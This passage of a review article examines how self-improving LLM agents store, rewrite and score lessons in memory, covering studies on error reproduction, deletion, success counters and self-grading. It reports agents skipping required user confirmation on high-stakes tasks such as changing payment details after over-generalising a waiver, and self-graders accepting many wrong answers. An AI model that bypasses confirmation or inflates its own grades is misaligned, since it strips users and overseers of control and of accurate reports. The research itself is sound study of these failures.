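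The results also depend heavily on random retrieval, whereas most memory systems rank entries by similarity to the task. Switching to similarity ranking cut the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3% when 10% of the starting records were false, but raised it from about 90% to 100% when 90% were false. In a check of the ranking method, the search returned the same eight records at every step, so the agent's new entries had no influence on what it read next. Chen and colleagues proposed two explanations for the change, but their tests supported neither. An agent with varied tasks would retrieve different entries each time, so both versions of the experiment give little evidence of how fast errors would spread in its memory.

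### Wrong lessons on realistic websites

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three benchmarks of web tasks. They used GPT-5 mini, gave the lesson-writing model the true result of each task, and ran every experiment three times. Both methods carry their lessons from task to task, so an early accident could influence every later task.

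Results varied more between runs when the agent had a memory. The spread rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, which covered two methods on 12 groups of tasks, divided by website or type of work. On the GitLab tasks in WebArena, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. If memory had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, 17 or more rises would occur about 3% of the time. However, the comparisons aren't fully independent, because both methods are compared with the same runs without memory. The pattern was also weaker for two other models, which showed a larger spread in only 12 of 24 measurements with ReasoningBank on WebArena.

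The order of the tasks mattered more. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 54.8% of WebArena tasks. ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 points in the benchmark's default order, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory lost more than five points.

The default order starts with easy tasks. The agent without memory solved about 75% of the first ones, but fewer than 40% of those in later stretches. Early lessons in that order would come mostly from successes, which fits the finding that early records matter most. But the experiment didn't track whether early errors caused the loss, which could have other causes. For example, some WebArena tasks change the websites, so a different order could make later tasks harder even without memory. And on VisualWebArena, a benchmark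 of tasks that involve images, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one.

The agent could only use a browser, but nobody had told the model that wrote its lessons. That model repeatedly recommended using an API, an interface through which programs exchange data directly. The advice was plausible but impossible to follow, and the agent retrieved it more and more often as the runs went on. Other stored lessons recommended asking the user for confirmation, although no user was there to reply. An agent that follows such a lesson may wait until its time runs out.

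Some lessons came from failures that the agent had misunderstood. In one task, the user wrote, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in an online shop, but it gave medical advice and failed. The model then stored a lesson to ask about a patient's symptoms and history before giving medical guidance. In another case, the agent correctly reported spending $0.00 on a certain day, but a faulty grader marked the answer wrong because it didn't match the expected "0". The resulting lesson was to look for purchases under other accounts. Both lessons address plausible gaps in the agent's work but are unrelated to why the runs failed.

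The clearest example of a strategy spreading comes from the map tasks. The map site sometimes failed to load a route, and in one run the agent had to say whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport. It took the coordinates from the web address, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, and multiplied by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. It correctly answered yes. The model stored the method as a "reliable fallback when live routing is unavailable", although a rough estimate had been good enough only because the drive was short.

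The earlier this strategy entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved and used it later. Ye and colleagues call such memories "contagious". Avoidance may contribute, because an agent that goes straight to the formula never finds out that the map is loading again. The counts show that the strategy spread through later runs with real lessons and real tasks, but not how many tasks it spoiled, since the estimate was sometimes good enough.

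Ye and colleagues then gave the lesson-writing model the grading criteria, a record of failed clicks and inputs, and an instruction to avoid API advice and requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's scores in the two shuffled orders rose from 49.8% to 52.7% and from 50.7% to 51.8%. Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the loss, though the recovery is about 44% if the loss is measured from the score of the agent without memory. The agent still did worse than it did without memory, and the cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

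## How rewriting passes errors into new lessons

The mistake in a wrong lesson can persist after the lesson's original text is gone. The agent follows the lesson, the log records what the agent did, and a model later reads that log and writes a new lesson that repeats the mistake in different words. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

### From a lesson to a run to a new lesson

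Suppose the export agent has read "always use small pages". The next night it requests 50 records at a time, and a request times out because of the backup. It retries with 10 records and happens to succeed. A model that reads this log could write "pages of 50 are too large for this server; use 10", even if it has never seen the original lesson. The log records both events accurately, but the agent tried a smaller page at midnight instead of the same page size at noon, because it had already learned from the first lesson to blame page size.

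Wang and colleagues write the path like this:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

Here $s_{\text{parent}}$ is a stored lesson, $e_j$ is a run by an agent that had the lesson in its input, $H$ is the set of runs that a model later reads, and $s_{\text{candidate}}$ is the lesson it writes from them. The probability that a bad lesson leads to another stored bad lesson in this way is a product of three factors:

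$$q \cdot \alpha \cdot \eta$$

The factor $q$ is the probability that $H$ includes a run exposed to a bad lesson, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new lesson is then bad too, and $\eta$ is the probability that the system stores it. If these were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, each round of writing would have a 16% chance of passing on an error. Errors don't have to multiply under this formula, since a filter that rejected every bad lesson would make $\eta$ zero.

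Some evidence supports each step. Chen, Bai and Yuille's experiments showed that agents often follow wrong advice. Wang and colleagues found a much weaker effect on 30 AppWorld tasks. Their agent succeeded on 23% of tasks without lessons and 20% with wrong lessons, a difference of about one task. With correct lessons, it succeeded on 40%.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how failed attempts can lead to bad lessons. GPT-5.4 worked through 200 puzzles and updated its memory from both successful and failed attempts. Two of the five lessons in the final memory described how to shift the "strokes" of "glyphs", although no puzzle involved anything of the kind. Zhang and colleagues had expected the failures to help the model remove bad lessons, but they traced this invented rule to a line of code that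 recurred in failed attempts and erased the leftmost cell of a row, a repeated mistake that the model had apparently taken for a technique.

The evidence for the whole cycle is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson as biased if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons written from runs in which the agent had read a flagged lesson were themselves flagged more often than other lessons, by up to 55 percentage points.

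Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but so would differences in task difficulty. If an agent retrieves a harmless lesson mainly for hard tasks, the lesson gets flagged, and its descendants probably get flagged for the same reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim a causal effect. They also don't give group sizes and haven't checked the totals against the detailed logs. A causal test would be to plant a wrong lesson in one of two identical agents and compare the lessons each later writes.

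### Why deletion leaves descendants

If a developer deletes the lesson "always use small pages", the newer lesson "use 10" remains because the system stores it as a separate entry. Even if the developer deletes both, the log still contains a failure with 50 records and a success with 10, so the next model to read it may again attribute the failure to page size.

Ding and colleagues describe deletion as a cascade because the same content may survive in logs, summaries, cached prompts and skills. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AfterDeleteBench*, using secret codes instead of lessons. Their system gave an agent a code, copied it into a summary and deleted the original message. One direct question then recovered the code from Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases, and never from a matching agent that hadn't received the code.

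The summary in that test was a word-for-word copy, so the code was easy to find. In a second test, only the code's parts survived, in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models still rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases. A model might rebuild a deleted lesson from old logs in a similar way, although inferring a cause is less mechanical than joining the parts of a code.

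When Saleh and colleagues also removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message, nobody could recover the code. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' memories more generally. After a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change to a tool, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use. The MEMOREPAIR method withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material and restores only the items that pass a check.

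This method keeps every outdated item out of use, but it may fail to restore much of the memory. After deletions, it restored 22% of the items it had classed as repairable on one benchmark and 5% on another. It also needs a complete record of which items were derived from which others. Ding and colleagues point out that systems whose summaries lose detail have already destroyed that record.

The log of a run influenced by a bad lesson is harder to deal with than a summary because it accurately records what happened, which leaves nothing to correct. But a system can label the log with the lessons the agent had read at the time, as Wang and colleagues did for their audit. A model that later read the log could then see why the agent tried only small pages.

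### Wrong lessons from correct solutions

Consolidation can also create errors even when every source run is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this with puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. They generated puzzles from six families, each with its own rule for selecting objects, such as "the largest object" or "objects inside a frame".

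GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its memory after each, going through the set ten times. With this memory, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single pass, it solved 18.

Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that the model fails on 54% of the puzzles, but in the body they give 54% as its accuracy. The counts support the body, because 10 correct out of 19 is an accuracy of 53%.

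The gap was smaller when the experiment was repeated ten times, with accuracy averaging 70.0% when the model consolidated the solutions as a batch and 55.8% when it updated its memory after each one. The original starting point of 100% is also misleading, because Zhang and colleagues chose these puzzles because they had been solved. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so new attempts without memory would likely score below 100% too.

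A larger comparison avoids most of this problem. It covers the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs:

| Memory | Average accuracy per run | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The fall from 58.5% to 38.5% is well outside the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about five points. The change after one round is also revealing. Average accuracy hardly moved, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles. A puzzle with an even chance of success would fail ten times in a row only once in 1,024 cases, so luck can't explain so many losses. The other 22 puzzles must have improved, to an accuracy of

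$$\frac{0.551 \times 33}{22} \approx 83\%$$

Without memory, their average was at most 63%, since each of the 11 lost puzzles had contributed at least 50%. The memory therefore made some puzzles easier for the agent and stopped it from solving others.

### Wrong groups, missing conditions and narrow experience

One reason is that the model merges lessons from unlike cases. In one run, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the same 19 puzzles, drawn from all six families, ten times. Its memory ended up with a single entry, a procedure for puzzles with a frame: treat the largest object as the frame, keep what is inside it, and hollow out those objects. A new puzzle then required erasing every object of one colour. The model followed the entry and returned an empty grid. It solved none of the ten test cases, compared with all ten without memory.

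Rewriting also removes the conditions under which advice applies. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote an initial memory from successful ALFWorld runs, and the much weaker GPT-5 nano updated it 200 times. Only one of the six types of household task requires the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp, but by the end, 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", whatever the task. The updates had also removed useful details, such as the fact that an agent can cool an object with the fridge without putting it inside. The largest of three solvers, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of 48 tasks with the initial memory, 22 with the final one and 19 without any memory.

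A model can drop conditions the first time it writes something down. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores. A remark such as "go ahead, no need to check with me" could become a note never to ask for confirmation. In the study, 93% of 599 such notes were rated as broader than the instruction behind them. These notes record preferences rather than causes, but a causal lesson can lose a condition such as "during the backup" in the same way.

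Narrow experience can also make lessons too specific. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles from a single family, it still did well on exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because its lessons described the particular examples instead of the method. An export agent that only ran at midnight could learn equally narrow rules, and nothing in its experience would show where they stop working.

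### Do stronger models avoid the decline?

Zhang and colleagues also let four recent models manage their own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries. They report the accuracy of each model on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
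| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose before they fell, but some of the decline comes from measuring it against each model's best score. The best of several scores is usually a lucky one, so later scores tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11 puzzles, which is harder to attribute to chance. At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still solved four more puzzles with its memory than without it.

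The same caution applies to a test of seven published memory systems, in which each system's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting. But long inputs don't explain the damage, because accuracy fell by less than four points when Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with the damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it found instructed the model to treat stored strategies as tentative and to ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning, so much of the improvement may have come from relying less on the memory.

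### Which part of an update does the damage?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed what it could see and do during each update:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Read and rewrite older lessons | 43.2% |
| Read older lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Read older lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0% |
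| Add new lessons without seeing older ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, the model scored 38.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting entries is the most damaging single step, but these figures don't support that ranking. Forbidding rewriting raised the score by 6.8 points, and hiding the older lessons as well raised it by another 20. Most scores in this table lack error ranges, and the score with rewriting varied by about seven points between runs.

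The gain from hiding older lessons suggests that errors can pass directly from one lesson to the next. All the source solutions were correct, so the errors could not have spread through the agent's own mistakes. Hiding the older lessons didn't help when the model updated its memory only once every eight puzzles, perhaps because it had fewer opportunities to build on earlier mistakes. The model also could not avoid duplicating lessons it couldn't see, and its memory eventually became too long to fit in the input.

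Even with the best of these memories, the model scored lower than it did with the solved puzzles themselves, so it lost some information the first time it wrote a lesson. It lost less when it waited for more evidence. With the ordinary method, accuracy was 59.0% when the model consolidated 32 puzzles at a time and 43.2% when it consolidated them one at a time.

### Keeping the runs and discarding the advice

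These results suggest storing runs and writing advice only when a task needs it. Wang and colleagues built such a system, called Anti-Persistence. It handles each task as follows:

1. It checks which ways of using past runs worked best on similar tasks.
2. It chooses one of four options: show the agent the runs unchanged, extract patterns of action from successes, draw a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures.
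3. It retrieves up to five similar runs of the kind it needs. For warnings, it can add one success for contrast.
4. Unless the agent is to see the runs unchanged, a model writes advice for this task alone.
5. The agent attempts the task. The system stores the run and its result and discards the advice.

Wang and colleagues compared this with storing only runs, only lessons, or both. Each agent practised for ten rounds of 50 tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The table shows average success rates over three repetitions, with Reflexion for comparison.

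| Model and benchmark | Runs | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% | 47.3% |
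| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% | 44.5% |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, it scored slightly below Reflexion on ALFWorld and the combined memory on ScienceWorld. With Llama on WebShop, it beat stored runs by only one point. It averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored runs and 49.0% for stored lessons.

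Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use past runs, so those averages can't show that discarding the advice caused the improvement. A separate test changed only whether the system kept the advice for later tasks. For Llama, discarding it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. The gains for Qwen were 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively.

This is good evidence that the stored advice did harm in these settings, but it doesn't show how. The harm may have come from error reproduction, or the old advice may have misled agents when they retrieved it.

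Vetting the lessons gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new lesson, Qwen's success rate on WebShop with a memory of lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues give no error ranges for either result.

### Are raw runs enough?

Zhang and colleagues found that giving an agent past runs often worked better than giving it lessons drawn from them. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 91% of the time with past runs in its input, 75% with ACE, 69% with Agent Workflow Memory and 52% with no memory.

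However, a model had summarized the runs in this comparison, so they weren't strictly raw. Lessons also worked better than runs in some cases. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with any selection of runs. In Fang and colleagues' earlier test, agents did best when given both complete runs and abstract scripts.

One practical reason for abstraction is that full records of runs are long. In the padding tests, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, and an agent that works every day would soon have more runs than fit in its input. Retrieving only a few runs avoids this, but success then depends on finding the right ones. For Qwen on ALFWorld, Anti-Persistence reached 86.0% with one retrieved run, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten.

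It is less clear whether Anti-Persistence saves compute. It made about 9.3 model calls per task on average, compared with 9.5 for stored runs and 10.2 for stored lessons. But stored runs needed fewer calls in five of the nine settings, and the number of calls doesn't reflect how much text each one contains. A short lesson takes little compute to read, whereas Anti-Persistence may have to work out the same advice again for every similar task.

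The other argument is that abstraction helps agents transfer what they learn to new tasks. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, presents it as a way to find patterns across runs and guide an agent through unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need abstraction, because raw histories keep growing and are hard to recombine. They recommend keeping the runs as evidence and consolidating selectively instead of after every task. However, their results don't show that models can choose the right moment. In ten-run tests with one puzzle shown at a time, a model that decided when to consolidate scored higher than one that had to consolidate at every step. With 8 or 32 puzzles at a time, it scored lower.

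### What discarded advice leaves behind

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Anti-Persistence does not completely break the cycle either. If the export agent succeeds while following temporary advice to use small pages, the system discards the advice but stores the run, and a model that later retrieves that run may write the same advice again. The advice also affects which option the system chooses next, because the system records how well each option worked.

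Agents can also draw the wrong rule from a raw record, even when no one has written a lesson. Liang and colleagues gave agents either full transcripts of sessions in which users had waived confirmation for minor chores, or the agents' own notes on those sessions. The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in less than 1% of cases. They skipped it in 10% to 60% of cases with transcripts and in 35% to 81% with notes. The agents applied the permission far beyond its original context, even when they had the transcripts, which still contained that context.

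Discarding advice also removes the record of why the agent made its choices. The stored export run would show small pages but not the advice that prompted them. A system could instead keep the advice with the log for anyone who later checks the run, and leave it out of the agent's input.

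## What success and failure counters can and cannot show

An easier safeguard than discarding advice is to keep each lesson and attach a *counter*, a tally of the successes and failures that followed its use. The system can then rank lessons by their record and delete those that are repeatedly followed by failure. This catches some wrong lessons, but it would probably not catch "always use small pages", because a lesson with no effect can still build up a good record.

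### Counting opinions and counting outcomes

ExpeL counts the votes of the model that edits its list of insights. Each new insight starts with a count of two. An upvote or an edit adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and the system deletes the insight when the count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues tell the model to upvote an insight that is strongly relevant to the task and to downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another. The count therefore measures relevance and fit with the rest of the list. It can't measure the results of following an insight, because the agent finishes its practice runs before the model writes any.

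Zhang and colleagues have ACE's Reflector tag every entry as helpful, harmful or neutral for reaching the correct answer, and these tags are meant to feed the counters. A tag may rest on good evidence, such as test results, but it is still a model's judgment about a cause. If the Reflector attributed the first timeout to page size, it could tag "always use small pages" as helpful for the same reason. The answer format required in the instructions printed for AppWorld has no field for the tags, so it is unclear how they would reach the counters. In one later experiment, pruning by an agent's own tags did not remove the harm in three of four settings.

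*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, a system that counts outcomes instead. For each lesson, it counts uses, "helps" and "hurts". The system retrieves five lessons for a task, and all five get a help if the task succeeds or a hurt if it fails. Lessons with a persistently bad record rank lower and become candidates for deletion. This method requires no model judgment about whether a lesson contributed, so a help means only that the task succeeded after the lesson was retrieved.

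Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents*, describe a more elaborate version called MACLA. It stores procedures, each with a goal, starting conditions, steps and an expected result, and counts the successful executions $\alpha$ and failed executions $\beta$ of each. The agent then picks the procedure with the highest expected utility:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathrm{Rel} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \cdot R_{\max} \;-\; \mathrm{Risk} \cdot \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \cdot C_{\text{fail}} \;+\; \lambda H$$

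Here $\mathrm{Rel}$ is the similarity between the procedure and the current situation, and $\mathrm{Risk}$ is the share of the procedure's past failures that happened in similar situations. $R_{\max}$ is the value of a success, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the penalty for a failure. $H$ is larger when the procedure's record is short, which encourages the agent to try little-used procedures, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $H$. If no procedure scores high enough, the agent works without one.

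| Design | What the system counts | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Upvotes and edits, minus downvotes | A model's view of relevance and duplication |
| ACE | Helpful and harmful tags | A model's view of what the entry contributed |
| SelfSuite | Successes and failures after retrieval | Judges that run on the agent's own model |
| MACLA | Successful and failed executions | Feedback from the task environment |

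### From a tally to an estimate

A raw success rate is misleading for short records, since one success in one run gives 100%. A common correction assumes that, before any runs, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the possible rates then follow a Beta distribution, whose mean and variance are

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(s+1)(f+1)}{(s+f+2)^2\,(s+f+3)}$$

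*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) compares a memory with 80 successes and 20 failures to one with eight successes and two failures. Both have a raw success rate of 80%. With the correction, the estimates are 0.79 and 0.75, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.12, so the system has a measure of how much less certain the second estimate is.

A more general form lets the developer choose the starting point. In Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Spatial Memory Agent*, a lesson that has earned a total reward of $c$ over $n$ uses scores

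$$\frac{\lambda v_0 + c}{\lambda + n}$$

where $v_0$ is the initial score and $\lambda$ is the number of runs that the initial score is worth. Setting $v_0$ to one half and $\lambda$ to two gives the previous formula. Every new lesson gets the same initial score, whether it came from a right or a wrong answer, so the run that produced a lesson doesn't count as evidence that the lesson works.

Success and failure counters help expose lessons drawn from a single event. On the morning after the first timeout, the lesson "always use small pages" has no successes and no failures, so its estimated success rate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The word "always" sounds certain, but the counter shows that nobody has tried the advice yet.

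### What counters do well

An agent can use counters to retire advice that keeps preceding failure. For example, the "N/A" lesson that Song and colleagues found preceded 24 failures in 24 attempts at three tasks. Its estimated success rate would have fallen to 1/10 after the first eight attempts and to 1/26, or about 0.04, after all 24. Simsek treats a memory as low-value when its raw success rate is below 0.4 after at least ten retrievals. That rule would have flagged this lesson during the second task. Because the 24 attempts covered only three tasks, they are weaker evidence than 24 separate tasks would be.

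Counters can also detect advice that has gone out of date. Simsek simulated an agent that retrieved from 20 sentences, one of which stated facts about Czechoslovakia. That sentence led to correct answers for the first 100 episodes and wrong ones afterwards. Its success rate fell from about 0.97 at the change to 0.17 after 3,000 episodes.

A long record of success delays this correction. A lesson with 90 successes and no failures would have to fail 136 times in a row before its estimate fell below 0.4. A system can react faster by giving old runs less weight, but its estimates then rest on fewer runs and vary more.

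In the most favourable conditions, success and failure counters can rank memories well by usefulness. Simsek assigned each of 100 simulated memories a known usefulness, drew eight at random for each episode, and set the chance of success to their average usefulness plus some noise. The rank correlation between the counters and true usefulness was 0.66 after 2,000 episodes and 0.89 after 10,000, or about 800 retrievals per memory. Few real agents will retrieve a lesson 800 times, and agents don't retrieve lessons at random unless someone designs them to.

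### A useless lesson with a score of 0.84

Suppose the export agent runs at various hours, and each export counts as one run. Before the lesson, 16 of 104 runs failed. The agent then reads "always use small pages" and makes another 104 runs, all with small pages. During the backup, which covers 24 of these runs, half of the exports fail. At other hours 5% fail. The expected number of failures is

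$$24 \times 0.5 + 80 \times 0.05 = 12 + 4 = 16$$

The counter therefore shows 88 successes and 16 failures, and the estimate is

$$\frac{88+1}{104+2} \approx 0.84$$

The failure rate has not changed, so the lesson has had no effect. Its record still looks solid, with a 95% range of about 0.77 to 0.91. More runs would narrow that range around 0.84 but would not show that the lesson has no effect, because this agent's exports succeed at that rate with or without it.

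The counter estimates how often runs succeed when the agent has the lesson. A developer needs to know how much the lesson changes that rate:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{lesson}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no lesson})$$

with everything else the same. Simsek is clear about this difference, describing the tally as a measure of association and leaving each memory's causal contribution as an open problem.

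Comparing the new record with the 104 earlier runs correctly gives a difference of zero here. But with 104 runs on each side, the uncertainty is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so a modest benefit or harm could go unnoticed. The comparison is also misleading if conditions change. If only four of the later runs had happened during the backup, about seven would have failed instead of 16. The estimate would have risen to 0.92, and the lesson would have appeared to prevent more than half of all failures.

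### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The same problem can make a good lesson look bad. Suppose another lesson tells the agent to retry once if an export fails during the backup, and the agent retrieves it only during those hours. If the retry has a 50% chance of succeeding, independent of the first attempt, the success rate during the backup rises from 50% to 75%. Over 24 runs, that gives 18 successes and an estimate of 19/26, or 0.73. A system that ranked lessons by this score would place the useless lesson about page size, at 0.84, above the retry lesson, even though retrying prevents half of the failures during the backup.

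Simsek produced this reversal in a simulation. Thirty highly useful memories appeared only in hard tasks (base success rate 28%), while 70 memories of mixed quality also appeared in easy tasks (78%). The rank correlation between the counters and true usefulness was −0.33, so the counters tended to rank better memories lower. Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14.

Separate tallies for different conditions therefore help somewhat, but only if the developer knows which conditions matter. In the export example, nobody has thought of the backup. Similarly, MACLA's risk term can steer the agent away from situations that resemble past failures, but only if the description of a situation includes whatever caused those failures.

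### Shared credit

Suppose the agent retrieves two lessons in each of the 104 runs: the one about page size, and one telling it to retry once after any failure. Retries reduce the expected failures to

$$24 \times 0.5^2 + 80 \times 0.05^2 = 6.2$$

After rounding, both counters show 98 successes and six failures, an estimate of 0.93. The useless lesson's estimate has risen from 0.84 to 0.93 because of the other lesson. As long as the agent always retrieves the two together, their counters will stay identical, however many runs it completes. Splitting the credit doesn't help either, because giving each lesson half of every success and half of every failure leaves its success rate unchanged.

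SelfSuite shares credit in this way among the five lessons it retrieves for each task. Zhang and colleagues' Spatial Memory Agent likewise gives the same reward to every lesson it retrieves for a question. A verifier with access to the correct answer provides reliable outcomes, but these don't show which lesson produced them.

Simsek tested an extreme case with two simulated memories whose true usefulness was 0.90 and 0.05. When they always appeared together, both had a success rate of about 0.49 after 10,000 episodes. When the better one appeared alone in 10% of episodes, the rates were still nearly equal, at 0.496 and 0.490. A meaningful gap appeared only at 30%, and that threshold depends on how the simulation is set up.

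Ordinary search can create such pairs. In the simulation with 20 sentences, one sentence described how to reverse a list in Python, and another described Python's list functions in general. The second didn't help with reversing a list, but the search often returned both, and both finished at 0.77.

### Alternatives the agent never tries

A lesson can keep a respectable score indefinitely while the agent avoids a better option, because a counter doesn't detect the avoidance. Suppose the invoice agent's tool A fails by chance and the agent stores "use tool B". Tool B succeeds 60% of the time, so after 100 runs the estimate is 61/102, or 0.60, well above the 0.4 at which Simsek would consider removing a memory. Tool A would have succeeded about 90 times, so the lesson led to about 30 additional failures, and no counter shows that they were avoidable.

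The uncertainty term in MACLA encourages the agent to try procedures with short records, but only those already in its memory. The system's deletion rule could also favour a lesson simply because the agent uses it often. Forouzandeh and colleagues score each procedure for deletion with a weighted sum of its success rate (0.5), its share of all uses (0.3) and how recently the agent used it (0.2).

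Suppose the page-size lesson has a success rate of 0.84, accounts for half of all uses, and was in use last night. It scores

$$0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.77$$

A lesson with a success rate of 0.95, a 1% share of uses and a recency value that has decayed to 0.37 scores only 0.55. MACLA is also designed to preserve procedures for different goals, which may keep this rarely used lesson in memory. Without such protection, frequent retrieval would help a useless lesson stay in memory.

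### A good score doesn't confirm the stated cause

Even a fair comparison tests only a lesson's advice. The earlier lesson was "export at five in the morning, because the network is quieter then". If 95 of 100 exports at that hour succeed, the estimate is 0.94, and a comparison with midnight would rightly show that the advice works. But the result would be the same whatever explanation the lesson gave. A counter can therefore justify keeping the advice, but not believing the explanation. A system could store the two separately, attaching the counter to the advice and marking the explanation as untested.

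### Counters built on the agent's own grades

In the examples so far, every run was correctly graded as a success or failure. In practice, the agent or a related model often does the grading. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models grade their own answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54%, and GPT-5.4 41%. On BIRD, a benchmark of answering questions by writing database queries, the self-grader accepted 76% of wrong queries and 90% of correct ones.

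Error rates like those on BIRD would make a counter nearly useless. If the true success rate after a lesson is $q$, the rate that the counter records is

$$0.90\,q + 0.76\,(1-q) = 0.76 + 0.14\,q$$

A lesson followed only by failures would score about 0.76 and one followed only by successes about 0.90, so no lesson would come near a deletion threshold of 0.4. These figures assume the grader makes errors at the same rate for every lesson. If the grader is most lenient about the mistakes a particular lesson encourages, that lesson could outscore a better one.

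Self-grading can also be too harsh. The judges in Asgari and colleagues' system also run on the agent's own model, and on one set of airline customer-service tasks they passed only 6% of tasks although 66% had succeeded. They therefore failed at least ten of every eleven successful tasks, so even good lessons would collect hurts. Removing the whole memory from this system lowered the average score by 6.4 points, but the effect varied so much between repeats that it could be noise, and the test didn't measure the ledger's effect separately.

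### How an inflated score spreads

A wrong entry with a high score can do damage in two ways: the system may retrieve it more often, or the agent may trust it more. Suppose a memory holds 90 correct answers with a score of 1 and ten wrong answers with a score of 0. The system retrieves an entry with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is its score and $T$ controls how strongly scores matter. With $T = 0.5$, the wrong answers make up

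$$\frac{10}{10 + 90\,e^{2}} \approx 1.5\%$$

of retrievals. If the grader wrongly gives them a score of 1 too, all entries become equally likely and the wrong ones make up 10%, which is 6.75 times as much.

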